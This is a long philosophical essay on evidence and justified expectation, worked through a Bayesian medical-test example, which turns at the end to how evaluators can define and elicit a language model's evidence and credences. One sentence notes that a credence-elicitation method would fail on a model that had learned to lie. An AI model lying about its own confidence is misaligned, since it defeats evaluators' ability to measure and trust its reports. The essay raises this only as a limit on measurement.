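This doctor based his answer on the right evidence, since he used only the prior and the error rates. Turri reports that many epistemologists have thought that basing a belief on good evidence is enough for doxastic justification. In his counterexample, Mr Ponens and Mr Lacy both know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that the Spurs will play the Pistons. Each concludes from these two premises alone that the Spurs will win. Ponens reasons in the normal way, but Lacy follows a rule that permits any conclusion from any two premises, so he could just as well have concluded that the Pistons would win. Turri compares such reasoners to a carpenter who has the finest tools and lumber but still has to use them properly.

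It is harder to say what makes a reason the one a person is using. On most accounts, the reason must cause the belief, but not every cause of a belief is a reason for it. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, a man is so surprised to see Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped cause this belief, but it isn't his evidence for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kevin McCain handles such cases by counting only direct causes as reasons, while Turri requires the causation to manifest one of the person's cognitive traits, such as a habit of reasoning in a certain pattern.

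Keith Lehrer thought that a reason need not cause the belief it justifies. He imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes, because the cards say so, that his client is innocent of the last of eight murders. The lawyer then finds a complicated argument that proves this, and recognises that it does. But he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims to have been found that the argument alone couldn't convince him, and only his faith in the cards keeps him believing. Lehrer held that the argument still gives him knowledge. Alvin Goldman replied that if the belief comes solely from the cards, the lawyer doesn't know that his client is innocent. Goldman seems to be right, since the lawyer would have believed the opposite if the cards had said so, however good the argument was. People can recite good arguments for beliefs they hold for other reasons, and tests of what a language model relied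 on have to allow for the possibility that it does the same.

*Does Doxastic Justification Have a Basing Requirement?* (2015) challenges the view that a justified belief must be based on an appropriate reason. But even if the doctor's lucky 9.1% counts as justified, we need to know how he reached it to predict how well he will do with the next patient.

### A sound step after a mistaken one

Mistakes also affect later conclusions. Suppose an agent wrongly infers P from its evidence, then correctly infers Q from P. Should it expect Q?

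Let P be that the patient has the condition, and Q that a scan next week will show a lesion. Scans show a lesion in 95% of people with the condition and 2% of people without it, whatever their test result. The doctor neglects the base rate and puts P at 90%. He then works out the probability of Q correctly from that figure:

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.02 ≈ 0.86

If he had started from the warranted 9.2%, the same calculation would have given a very different answer:

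0.092 × 0.95 + 0.908 × 0.02 ≈ 0.11

So, given his evidence, he should think a lesion is unlikely. But it would be strange for him to be nearly sure that the patient is ill and expect a clean scan. He seems to be under some pressure to expect Q, and we need to say what kind.

Way, in *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements*, compares two ways of stating the requirement for outright beliefs.

*Narrow scope: if you believe P, and believe that P implies Q, then you are rationally required to believe Q.*

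*Wide scope: you are rationally required not to believe P, and believe that P implies Q, without believing Q.*

Under the narrow version, anyone who believes P should believe Q, however they came to believe P. Way thinks this fails when the belief in P comes from wishful thinking, because the belief in Q would then be irrational too. The same applies when the belief in P comes from neglecting the base rate. The wide version rules out only believing P without believing Q. The doctor can comply with it by giving up his belief in P, so the pressure to make his beliefs fit together doesn't mean he should expect Q.

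A similar requirement applies to probabilities, which are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. A doctor who gives 90% for the illness and 86% for the lesion is coherent, and so is one who gives 9.2% for the illness and 11% for the lesion. If a colleague persuades the first doctor to correct only his prediction about the scan, he will give 90% for the illness and 11% for the lesion. The 11% fits his evidence, but the two figures together are incoherent, so he has to correct his probability for the illness as well.

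The doctor can infer from his incoherence that he has made a mistake, but not where he made it. Trpin and Justin, in *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, simulate agents that likewise treat a drop in coherence as a sign of error, even when the source is unclear. The doctor could restore coherence by raising his figure for the lesion back to 86%, or by deciding, because he can't bear the thought of a lesion, that the patient must be healthy. Neither would be good reasoning. Way accepts that wide-scope requirements don't rule out such responses, and holds that we also need *basing principles* about what a person may base a change of mind on.

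Worsnip names these standards in *Evidence-Coherence Conflicts Revisited*. Someone is *substantively* rational when her attitudes respond correctly to her reasons, which for beliefs means her evidence, and *structurally* rational when her attitudes fit together. His example is a climate change denier who knows about decisive expert testimony against her view. Her beliefs might be consistent with one another, but they would still be substantively irrational. The same is true of the doctor who says 90% and 86%.

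The doctor's evidence and the demand for coherence don't conflict, because he satisfies both by saying 9.2% and 11%. Worsnip thinks real conflicts may arise elsewhere, for example in versions of the preface paradox. Suppose an author has made 100 independent claims, each 99% probable on her evidence. The chance that all of them are true is only about 37%. Worsnip argues that she may believe each claim but may not believe that they are all true. If so, even coherence doesn't require people to believe everything that follows from their beliefs. It may therefore be hard to make outright beliefs both coherent and well supported, but if the author states probabilities instead, she can give 99% for each claim and about 37% for all of them together.

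So the doctor shouldn't expect Q. His belief that a lesion is very likely if the patient is ill is sound, but he can use it to predict a lesion only if he has good reason to think she is ill.

The answer is different if the doctor has separate evidence for Q, such as a scan last year that showed a permanent lesion. He then has propositional justification for expecting one next week. But if he ignores that scan and expects a lesion only because he thinks the patient has the condition, his expectation is warranted without being doxastically justified. On McCain's account, he bases it on his belief in P, not on the test result that led him to P. On Marshall Swain's account, he also bases it on the earlier reasons in the chain. On either account, his expectation depends on a belief he shouldn't hold.

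### How much inference to demand

The calculation for the positive test takes three lines, so it is fair to expect a doctor to get it right. Many inferences are much harder, but standard probability theory has the same requirements however hard the inference is. An agent must assign probability 1 to every logical truth, and it can't be more confident in a claim than in anything the claim entails. An agent that always met these conditions would be *logically omniscient*, meaning that it would never fail to see what followed from its beliefs.

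Logical omniscience is a strange standard for people. Before Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, a mathematician who knew that many cases had been checked without a counterexample could reasonably have been confident, but not certain, that the theorem was true. But if the theorem followed from axioms she accepted, a logically omniscient agent in her place would have been certain, so by that standard her caution was a mistake.

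Suppose a *bounded reasoner*, someone with limited time and computing power, wants to know whether 8,051 is prime. About 11% of numbers of that size are. If she checks that it isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, she can raise her estimate to about 42%, because those checks rule out most numbers that aren't prime. If she also rules out 7, 11 and 13, she can raise it to about 58%. Then she tries 83 and finds that 83 × 97 = 8,051, so her estimate drops to zero. She had all the information she needed from the start, but her earlier estimates were sensible for the amount of arithmetic she had done.

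Gilbert Harman argued that there is no straightforward connection between what follows from a person's beliefs and how the person ought to reason. *The Normative Status of Logic*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses *bridge principles*, which philosophers who disagree with him have proposed to connect the two. One difficulty is that every belief has infinitely many consequences, most of them useless. Someone who believes it is raining doesn't also need to believe that it is raining or Napoleon was a fish. John Broome's principle, quoted in *Rationality, reasoning and rules*, avoids this clutter by applying only if the person "cares" whether the consequence is true. It doesn't help when the consequence takes a long chain of reasoning to derive, as with Fermat's theorem, which was hard to prove however much mathematicians cared about it.

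One could instead limit the demand to inferences the person can make. Turri's account of propositional justification suggests how. He thinks that a proposition is justified for someone because she has at least one way of coming to believe it that would make her belief doxastically justified. A doctor who has never heard of Bayes' rule may still have a way to reach 9.2%, by imagining 1,000 women and counting, but no mathematician in 1900 had a way to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. *The priority of propositional justification* (Demircioglu 2019) defends the more usual view that propositional justification is prior to doxastic justification.

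Tying the standard to ability also has the drawback of lowering it for worse reasoners. A doctor who couldn't do even simple arithmetic might have no way to reach 9.2%, but it would be odd to conclude that his evidence supported some other figure. John MacFarlane makes a related objection to the idea that ignorance of logic leaves people freer to believe what they like. He says people want to know what follows from their beliefs partly to find out which ones to revise.

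The right standard depends on what it is for. Steinberger (2018), in *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, argues that philosophers in this debate have failed to distinguish directions for a reasoner from other kinds of assessment. If we are marking an answer about whether 8,051 is prime, we should compare it with the correct answer, which is that it isn't. If we are advising someone who has only checked whether 2, 3 and 5 divide it, it is better to tell her to give a 42% chance that it's prime for now, and to keep dividing if the answer matters. An evaluator who calls an expectation unwarranted therefore has to decide how much calculation the agent should have done. This decision hardly matters for the positive test, where a few lines of arithmetic are enough, but it matters a good deal for problems that take hours.

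### Reasons to doubt one's own reasoning

People sometimes learn that they are especially likely to have made a mistake. In one of Christensen's cases, a medical resident diagnoses a patient and prescribes treatment, and a nurse then tells him that he has been awake for 36 hours. He becomes less confident and plans to recheck his thinking. In another, two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, as they have done for years with equal accuracy. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should now be about equally confident in the two answers.

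Christensen calls this sort of information *higher-order evidence*, a term he takes from Thomas Kelly. The information affects the resident's confidence in his diagnosis, although his lack of sleep has nothing to do with what is wrong with the patient. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) use the idea to study how cross-examination can succeed.

In one of Christensen's cases, a volunteer gets a practice question stating that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull. He correctly concludes that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then tell him that his coffee contained a drug that makes 80% of people almost always get such questions wrong, while they feel normal. Christensen thinks the volunteer should become much less confident in his answer, even if he is one of the 20% who are immune.

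But the premises of the puzzle entail his answer whatever else he learns, so news of the drug leaves the evidence as strong as before. A friend who solved the same puzzle without drinking the coffee has no reason to doubt her answer. By contrast, learning that a murder suspect has an identical twin weakens the evidence of guilt for everyone. Christensen concludes that the volunteer has to set aside (*bracket*) his original reasons, at least to some extent. Otherwise he could argue that he must be immune, because drugged people get the answer wrong and he got it right. The experimenters have videos of drugged people confidently making this argument for absurd answers.

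Bracketing also has a strange effect on predictions. Suppose a scientist thinks on Sunday that an experimental result would be excellent evidence for her hypothesis. She can think that if she gets the result on Monday, the hypothesis will very probably be true, even if someone has put a drug that impairs reasoning in her coffee. But if she learns on Monday that she got the result and that her coffee was drugged, she shouldn't be confident of the hypothesis. So she can foresee on Sunday that learning about the drug would make it reasonable for her to doubt something that was very probably true.

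In the medical example, as with the bill, two equally reliable doctors might read the same file and disagree, one saying 9% and the other 91%. If each gives the two answers equal weight, both should put the chance of illness at about 50%, although the file supports 9.2%. Some philosophers, including Kelly, think that the doctor who calculated correctly may rely at least partly on his own reasoning to discount his colleague's answer. But he can't tell from the disagreement alone which of them made the mistake.

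Lasonen-Aarnio's *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat* (2013) argues that higher-order evidence doesn't have the power that Christensen gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* illustrates the underlying problem with a pilot, Aisha, who correctly works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning without the person noticing. Pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Suppose that her evidence entails her conclusion.

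1. Aisha's original evidence entails that she has enough fuel.
2. Her total evidence still entails this after she learns about the hypoxia.
3. Rationality requires people to believe what their evidence entails.
4. So rationality requires her to believe that she has enough fuel. (From 2 and 3)
5. Rationality also requires her to suspend judgement, because she may well have miscalculated.
6. So rationality requires her to violate one of its own requirements. (From 4 and 5)

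Lasonen-Aarnio rejects step 5. She argues that anyone who accepts it needs a theory on which a belief is justified only if it comes from following correct rules and the person lacks strong evidence that it doesn't. But then the correct rules can require Aisha both to believe that she has enough fuel and to suspend judgement.

We could add an exception for hypoxia to the rule for reading fuel gauges, but Aisha might also get evidence that she had misapplied the exception. If we ranked the rules, she might get evidence that she had misapplied the ranking. A single master rule that gave the right response to every situation would be too complicated for anyone to grasp. It would also have to be immune to doubts about whether someone had followed it, and if one rule can be immune, it isn't clear why the ordinary rules can't be. Lasonen-Aarnio also finds problems with accepting that rationality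 sometimes makes impossible demands. She concludes that a belief can be justified even when the person has what looks like strong evidence that it isn't.

The problem remains if one instead rejects step 3 on the grounds that believing whatever one's evidence entails would require logical omniscience. Aisha, unlike the mathematician in 1900, has done the calculation correctly. The problem also arises when the evidence makes a conclusion very probable without entailing it. And Christensen argues that even an agent who never made mistakes could get misleading evidence that she had made one, and that she couldn't rationally ignore it.

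Lasonen-Aarnio's view has the awkward consequence that Aisha should believe both that she has enough fuel and that her evidence probably doesn't support this. Sophie Horowitz objects that if this combination is rational, Aisha could use it to talk herself out of her doubts. After several such flights, she could count up her conclusions, treat each one as true because she believes it, and decide from this perfect record that hypoxia never affects her, which is plainly bad reasoning.

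Defenders of step 5 have also answered the argument directly. Conee says in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that one of Lasonen-Aarnio's supporting arguments relies on an unjustifiable assumption. Skipper replies in *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* to her claim that a two-part theory leads to dilemmas. Worsnip accepts that Aisha's evidence may conflict with the demand for coherence, but thinks coherence takes precedence in cases like hers.

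If 100 pilots at Aisha's altitude trusted their calculations, about 50 would be wrong about their fuel. Doubting the calculation is a good policy for pilots who can't tell whether hypoxia has affected them, though it makes those who calculated correctly less accurate. Lasonen-Aarnio could accept the policy and still say that a correct calculation justified Aisha's belief. Someone on the ground who has checked her figures can likewise say that they show enough fuel for the flight, but until that person radios her, Aisha has good reason not to set out across the Pacific.

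## Which evidence counts, and whether it settles a single expectation

To compare someone's expectation with their evidence, we first have to decide what that evidence includes. Aisha had her gauges and maps in front of her, but it is less clear whether to count things a person has heard and forgotten, reports they left unread, or answers they could have got by asking an obvious question. Even a complete list of the evidence may not determine a single probability, because people who agree about everything on it can start from different priors.

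### Four answers for one patient

Suppose the doctor whose patient tested positive is considering only the 1% prior and the test result. Three other facts are relevant. In the spring, the patient told him that her sister has the condition, which triples a person's odds of having it, but he has forgotten this. He also hasn't opened the report in her file of a scan she had this week. The scan shows no lesion, as is true of 5% of people with the condition and 98% of people without it, so its likelihood ratio is about 0.05. Finally, the manufacturer wrote to every clinic last month to say that the batch of tests he used gives a false positive in 90% of healthy people, but he never reads these notices. The test also detects 90% of real cases, so a positive result from that batch has a likelihood ratio of 1 and provides no evidence about whether she has the condition.

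If the pieces of evidence are independent in Turing's sense, the warranted probability depends on how many of them we count.

| Evidence counted | Odds of illness | Warranted probability |
|---|---|---|
| What he has in mind (the prior and the positive result) | 10:99 | 9.2% |
| Also what he knows but hasn't recalled (the sister) | 30:99 | 23% |
| Also what is available to him (the clean scan) | 1.5:99 | 1.5% |
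| Also what he should have found out (the faulty batch) | 0.15:99 | 0.15% |

The doctor's evidence should include more than what he has in mind. Otherwise forgetting would never be a mistake, and a doctor who forgot the positive result would be right to say 1%. So the sister should count, at least if he would remember her when he asked himself about the family history. There is no sharp line between a fact that comes back after a moment's thought and one that would take a week of prompting.

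The scan is a harder case. *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* quotes a passage in which Conee and Feldman apply evidentialism to the evidence a person has, "however one came to possess that evidence". They accept that irresponsible conduct can lead to justified beliefs. On their view, a doctor who hasn't opened the file should say 23%, though he was wrong not to open it.

Probability theory gives some support to this. Suppose he remembers the sister and knows that the report is there, but not what it says. There is about a 24% chance that it shows a lesion, which would raise his answer to 94%, and a 76% chance that it is clean, which would lower it to 1.5%. The weighted average is 23%, so knowing that the report exists gives him no reason to change his answer. It does give him a very good reason to read the report before doing anything else.

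### What someone should have known

Some philosophers think that neglected evidence also counts against the belief itself. Goldberg (2017), in *Should have known*, argues that a person sometimes should have known something even though she couldn't have known it from the evidence she had at the time. This happens when she doesn't know something she would need to know to meet other people's legitimate expectations about her knowledge. These expectations are demands, in Basu's sense, rather than predictions.

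*Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* illustrates the view with a doctor who believes that stress causes stomach ulcers because he hasn't read the widely available research showing that bacteria cause them. People are entitled to expect doctors to keep up with the literature, so on Goldberg's view the doctor's belief isn't justified, however well it fits what he has read. Similarly, a job applicant who meets every stated requirement but comes to the interview in shorts and flip-flops fails to do something people are entitled to expect.

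Goldberg describes the effect of neglected evidence as a ceiling. A belief can be no more justified than it is on the person's actual evidence, or than it would have been if she had also acquired the evidence she should have had. Benton tries to express this ceiling in probabilities in *Knowledge and Evidence You Should Have Had*, and objects that if the unread evidence has already lowered her justification, reading it would seem to make no further difference, when surely it should. Goldberg also accepts that unread evidence against a belief counts even when the person has good reason to think it would support her.

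Applying the ceiling to both illness and health creates a further problem. The doctor's actual evidence, including the sister, limits his confidence that the patient is healthy to 77%. The evidence he should have had limits his confidence that she is ill to 0.15%. But the two probabilities have to add up to 100%, so no coherent answer stays under both ceilings. Benton allows that Goldberg could respond by no longer describing justification in terms of probability. The ceiling makes better sense for outright belief, because a doctor who isn't justified in believing either that the patient is ill or that she is healthy can suspend judgement.

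It is also unclear which expectations create an obligation to know something. Benton imagines an academic who has always returned her referee reports within a week. People who know this reasonably expect the next one just as quickly, but she breaks no rule if it takes longer, because their expectation is only a prediction. Other expectations are demands, and some demands are bad. *Evidence You Should Have Had and Resistance* describes a society whose members customarily distrust people who report sexual assault. Nobody there expects anyone to take such reports seriously, so Goldberg's account seems to imply that people may ignore them and still be justified in believing that the accused are innocent.

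Gilbert Harman held that evidence a person doesn't possess can stop her from having knowledge even though her belief remains justified. Goldberg (2024), in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, argues instead that such evidence either has no bearing on knowledge in Harman's cases or undermines it by defeating justification. He acknowledges that the second option rests on a minority view. *Against normative defeat* (2021) rejects that view and says its supporters have typically appealed to their intuitions about ordinary cases.

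### Foreseeability

Courts also have to decide what people should have known. In negligence law, harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have recognised the risk. In *Vaughan v Menlove*, an 1837 English case, a man built a hayrick near his neighbour's cottages. People warned him it might catch fire, and he said he would chance it. When it burned the cottages down, his lawyers argued that he had honestly followed his own best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of an ordinarily prudent person.

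The standard also depends on what was known at the time. In 1947, two men were paralysed after spinal anaesthetics at an English hospital. In *Roe v Minister of Health*, the court found that disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers, a danger anaesthetists generally didn't know about in 1947. The Court of Appeal decided in 1954 that nobody had been negligent, and Lord Justice Denning warned against looking at the accident "with 1954 spectacles". So the law can hold a doctor responsible for ignoring what his profession knew when he acted, but not for failing to know what it discovered later.

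Harm can be foreseeable without being probable. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball hit a woman standing in the road outside the ground. Players had hit balls into the road about six times in 30 years. The House of Lords accepted that the club could have foreseen another ball landing there, but thought the risk too small to require more precautions. The harm was foreseeable in the sense that the club should have given it some probability, without necessarily expecting anyone to get hurt.

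Negligence law judges conduct and considers how burdensome a precaution would have been. A doctor doesn't have to order every test that might change his mind, but opening a file takes only a minute. It therefore seems best to judge the doctor's inference by the evidence he had, including what he could readily recall, and to judge his inquiry separately by the evidence he should have gathered. If he remembers the sister and says 23% without opening the file, he has reasoned well from inadequate evidence. An evaluator has to choose which of the two to judge before marking any answers, and the choice is at least as important for a language model, whose evidence is harder to list.

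### Uniqueness and permissivism

The *uniqueness thesis* is the view that a given body of evidence permits only one rational attitude to any proposition. If it is true, two people with the same evidence but different credences in a proposition can't both be rational. *Permissivism* is the view that some bodies of evidence permit more than one rational attitude to a proposition.

Schoenfield's *Permission to Believe* (2014) defends permissivism. She begins with Gideon Rosen's example of paleontologists who have studied the same evidence but disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, though none of them need be irrational. Alvin Goldman points out that two people rarely share all their evidence, since each has a lifetime of other experience. Schoenfield replies that the evidence about dinosaurs is mostly in books and papers that any paleontologist can read. If we also counted all that other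 experience, we could no longer say that a paleontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher who has shopped at more grocery stores in Ohio.

She also doubts that anything could make one exact number the rational credence that there are more than 300 elephants. Principles such as "infer to the best explanation" aren't precise enough, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried and failed to find principles that were. A defender of uniqueness can say that the right number exists even if nobody can work it out, but what makes that number right is then mysterious.

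Roger White's main argument against permissivism is that it makes beliefs arbitrary. Suppose someone's evidence permits her to believe either a proposition or its denial. White imagines two pills, one that causes each belief. She can examine the evidence or take a pill at random. If both beliefs are rational, she will end up with a rational belief either way, so it is hard to see why examining the evidence should be more likely to lead her to the truth. But examining the evidence is plainly better, so White concludes that the two beliefs can't both be rational.

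Schoenfield answers that what it is rational to believe depends partly on a person's *epistemic standards*, the ways that person gets from evidence to beliefs. For someone who thinks in probabilities, these are her priors and conditional probabilities. Having standards involves thinking that they tend to lead to the truth. She therefore has a reason to refuse a pill that would change only her belief, since it might leave her with one that her standards reject. She also has a reason to refuse a pill that would change her standards, since she now thinks the new ones less reliable. Both reasons hold even if she admits that a person with other standards could rationally reach the opposite conclusion.

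White could ask why someone trusts her own standards if other standards are just as rational. Schoenfield replies that nobody, including believers in uniqueness, can justify their most basic standards without relying on them. She is right, but believers in uniqueness don't have to admit that rival standards are equally rational. It remains puzzling how someone can admit this and still think her own standards are more likely to lead to the truth.

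Schoenfield's reply allows different people to disagree rationally, but it doesn't allow one person to choose freely between two beliefs, because no single set of standards supports both. Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016) therefore argue against rational disagreement between people in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*. They contend that uniqueness is part of the best explanation of why promoting rationality is valuable.

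Thomas Kelly also argues that people with the same evidence can reasonably differ. An abstract on his *Online Papers* page describes his reply to White as an argument against the claim that evidence singles out one rational attitude "for any agent". Part of the reply draws on William James's remark that we want both to believe truths and to avoid errors. Horowitz's *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"* illustrates this part with two people who have the same evidence about an election. The one who cares more about believing truths gives the Democrat a 70% chance of winning, while the one who cares more about avoiding errors gives her 60%. Kelly finds it plausible that each is reasonable given their goals, though he doesn't fully endorse the argument.

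Horowitz objects that a difference in goals doesn't usually justify a difference in credence. A common way to represent such goals is with *proper scoring rules*, which score probabilities so that a person always expects the best score from her own credence. One such rule takes the squared distance between the credence and the truth as a penalty. Someone who thinks the Democrat has a 60% chance expects these penalties:

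- for saying 60%: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24
- for saying 70%: 0.6 × 0.3² + 0.4 × 0.7² = 0.25

Other proper rules reward boldness or caution differently, but under all of them she expects to score best by staying at 60%, so adopting a different one gives her no reason to move to 70%. Horowitz considers allowing other kinds of scoring rule, but thinks the drawbacks are significant. Horowitz's objection doesn't affect Schoenfield's version of permissivism, in which people differ in their standards rather than their goals. For people who reason with probabilities, much of the dispute is therefore about priors.

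### One test result and three priors

Suppose three doctors see the same positive result, with its likelihood ratio of 10, but start from different priors.

| Prior | Prior odds | Posterior odds | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1:99 | 10:99 | 9.2% |
| 5% | 1:19 | 10:19 | 34.5% |
| 50% | 1:1 | 10:1 | 90.9% |

The first doctor may be using the rate in the general population and the second the rate among patients referred to his clinic. If the second doctor knows that this patient was referred, he has more evidence than the first, so their disagreement doesn't support permissivism. The third may have chosen even odds because he has no idea how common the condition is. If he knew the 1% rate, he would be wrong to neglect it. Permissivists can agree, since they don't claim that every body of evidence allows more than one expectation. Their view is more plausible where there is no known rate,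 as with Turing's cipher rule.

More evidence makes the choice of prior less important. After three independent positive results, the doctors' posteriors would be 91%, 98% and 99.9%. The first and third doctors would still be 20 decibans apart, but both would think the patient was very probably ill.

If we agree on the prior, we can check the final answer. With a 1% prior and this test, 9.2% is right and 34.5% is wrong. Even without an agreed prior, we can check the direction and size of the change. Each doctor in the table correctly moved 10 decibans towards illness, which corresponds to the test's likelihood ratio of 10. A doctor who moved from 5% to 50% would have gone too far, since that requires a likelihood ratio of 19, and one who became less confident of illness after the positive result would have moved in the wrong direction. The same check is useful for language models, whose priors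 may be hard to justify.

This check does not assess the doctor's starting probability. Someone who was 99% sure that the patient was ill because he disliked her complexion would correctly move to 99.9%. The check also requires agreement about the likelihood ratio. Here the test's error rates determine that ratio, but there are no such rates for Clifford's ship, and on Schoenfield's view people may rationally differ about such conditional probabilities too.

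We can also ask whether the answer falls within a permissible range. If the likelihood ratio is 10 and any prior from 1% to 5% is reasonable, then any posterior from 9.2% to 34.5% is permissible. An answer of 90% is well outside that range, since it would require a prior of about 47%. But an answer inside the range can still come from a mistake. A doctor who starts at 1% and says 30% has treated the likelihood ratio as if it were 42, so when we know his prior, we should also check how much he changed his estimate.

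Some philosophers think that a single person should sometimes have a range of probabilities, called an *imprecise credence*. A doctor whose evidence shows only that the rate is between 1% and 5% could use that whole range as his prior, update each number in it, and end up with a range of 9.2% to 34.5%. Someone who accepts uniqueness can agree, and say that this range is the only rational response to the doctor's evidence. An evaluator who takes this view should accept the range as an answer, and could fairly call a doctor who insisted on exactly 20% too precise. On a permissivist view, 20% might be fine.

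A range can also be too wide to be useful. If a doctor's prior included every number between 0 and 1, so would his posterior, however many positive results he saw. He would learn nothing from the test, so he needs some reason to rule out extreme priors before he sees the result.

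## What counts as a language model's evidence and as its expectation

To judge the doctor, we had to decide whether his evidence included the sister he had forgotten and the scan report he hadn't opened. The same decision is harder for a language model. Its developers train it on a huge amount of text, users then give it more, and either could count as its evidence. Its expectation is also less obvious than the doctor's. A model can state one probability, assign another to the word "yes", and make choices that fit a third.

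### Where a model's evidence could come from

The clearest candidate for a language model's evidence is the prompt, the text it receives before it answers. If the prompt contains the 1% prior, the error rates and the positive result, the model has everything the doctor had. Many systems also let a model search a collection of documents or run tools such as a calculator, and add the results to the text it works from. A document that the model could have retrieved but didn't is like the unopened scan report. It matters for judging how well the model searched, but not for judging whether its answer fits what it found.

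Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and then base their answer partly on that text. This reasoning isn't new information about the patient, and a model that treats it as further evidence counts the same test result twice. If the reasoning contains a mistake, a conclusion isn't warranted just because it follows from that mistake. But earlier reasoning does affect how much calculation we can expect. A model that has already written that 83 × 97 = 8,051 should not then give 8,051 a 42% chance of being prime.

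Listing what a model absorbed in training is much harder, because nobody can say exactly what it retains from so much text. It may be unable to recall a fact that appeared there only once. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes two phases of training. In pre-training, developers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting how passages of text continue. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters further, often using people's ratings of its answers. After training, a standard model starts every conversation in the same state, so it is natural to treat training as the source of the model's prior and the prompt as new evidence.

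Herrmann and Levinstein considered judging a model's beliefs by whether they are reasonable given its training data and prompts, but preferred to judge them by their accuracy on questions where the model ought to do well. Reasonableness is harder to test, because it is difficult to know which falsehoods a model should believe after training on most of the high-quality internet. They also wanted beliefs to explain why models succeed, and true beliefs do this better than merely reasonable ones. They allow that reasonableness might be a better standard for a model trained on specially selected or artificial text. Reasonableness is also much easier to test when the evidence is a short prompt, since the evaluator can write the prompt and calculate what it supports.

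### When the prompt contradicts training

Suppose a prompt includes the information that 1% of adults have diabetes and that an adult has tested positive on a test with the same error rates as before. The model has probably learned in training that the true rate is nearer 10%. The likelihood ratio is still 10, but the warranted probability that this adult has diabetes depends on which rate we use.

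| Evidence about the base rate | Prior | Warranted probability |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt alone | 1% | 9.2% |
| Training alone | 10% | 53% |
| Both, treated as equally credible | 5.5% | 37% |

So a model that answers 53% may have failed to use the prompt, or it may have sensibly corrected it. A student who wants help with a textbook exercise wants 9.2%, but a patient who has copied the wrong figure from a website would be better off if the model corrected it. If the prompt is about young adults at one clinic, the two figures may not conflict, because 1% could be right for them and 10% for adults in general.

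An evaluator can avoid most of this by inventing the disease. A model can't have learned the prevalence of a condition that doesn't exist, so the prompt is its only source for the figure. But the model may have learned in training that most diseases are rare, so the prompt should state the prior. Invented cases may also be unlike the ones people ask about.

Alternatively, the evaluator can keep the real disease and tell the model to use only the figures in the text. The question then becomes what would follow if those figures were correct. But a model that still answers 53% may have calculated correctly but not followed the instruction, so the evaluator can't treat every wrong answer as a mistaken inference.

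A third method is to first ask for the model's probability without the test result, as a baseline. The evaluator can then check how much the result changed the model's probability, as with the three doctors who started from different priors, and doesn't have to decide which base rate the model's training supports. But training can also contradict the prompt about the likelihood ratio.

### Getting a probability from a model

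The simplest way to find out what a model expects is to ask it for a number, but the number may change when the question is repeated. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models the same medical questions several times, and the answers to a question had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points on average. An evaluator trying to tell whether a model expects 9% or 15% therefore needs to ask more than once.

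Another method uses the probabilities that a model calculates in order to produce text. Models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and assign a probability to each possible next one. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose deriving a model's credence in a claim from its response to "Is it the case that …?" Suppose we ask in this way whether the patient has the condition. The model gives "yes" a probability of 4%, other ways of agreeing 2%, all ways of disagreeing 54%, and replies that avoid the question 40%. Counting only "yes" leaves out the other agreements, and counting all agreement still gives too low a figure, because so much of the probability goes to evasive replies. They therefore divide agreement by agreement and disagreement together:

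credence = 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.54) = 10%

They exclude replies such as "I am quite sure that she has it". A reply should sound as confident as the model's credence is high, and nobody could check whether it does if the reply's wording had helped to determine that credence.

A serious difficulty with this method is that a model that puts the chance of illness at 9% has good reason to answer "no" every time, since "no" is probably correct. The method would then measure its credence as near zero. Hofweber and colleagues say that the probability of "yes" should rise with the model's confidence, other things being equal. That may be true, but the two numbers could still differ. They also note that their method would not work on a model that had learned to lie.

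We can also ask a question many times and count the answers. If a model replies immediately with one word, the counts will usually approach its token probabilities, so the same difficulty arises. If it reasons first, the counts show how often its reasoning ends in "yes". *Depth or Description?* (Sengupta, 2026) used repeated answers in a guessing game with 111 possible items. Two models, Qwen and GLM, each answered yes-or-no questions about every item. Sengupta used six requests per item to estimate the probabilities and three more to test the resulting strategies. The probabilities learned from one model's answers didn't work for the other unless the planning allowed for both. For situations with no data, Sengupta read probabilities from tokens instead, and found them only as useful as a few labelled examples.

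When a model answers in ordinary prose, an evaluator can have a second model, a judge, convert the wording into a number. One judge might convert "Diabetes is unlikely but can't be ruled out" to 5% and another to 20%. A judge that sees the test's error rates might calculate 9% from them and assign that figure to a vague answer, so it is safer to show the judge only the answer.

Finally, we can try to infer a probability from what a model chooses. Economists do this with people by offering them bets, or by paying them for forecasts using a proper scoring rule, which rewards honest answers. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a model can't receive the payment and might not care about money if it could. If we don't know a model's preferences, we can infer little about its probabilities from its choices. For example, if missing an illness is ten times as bad as treating a healthy person, treatment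 makes sense when the probability of illness is above about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. A model that recommends treatment could therefore hold a probability of 10% or 90%.

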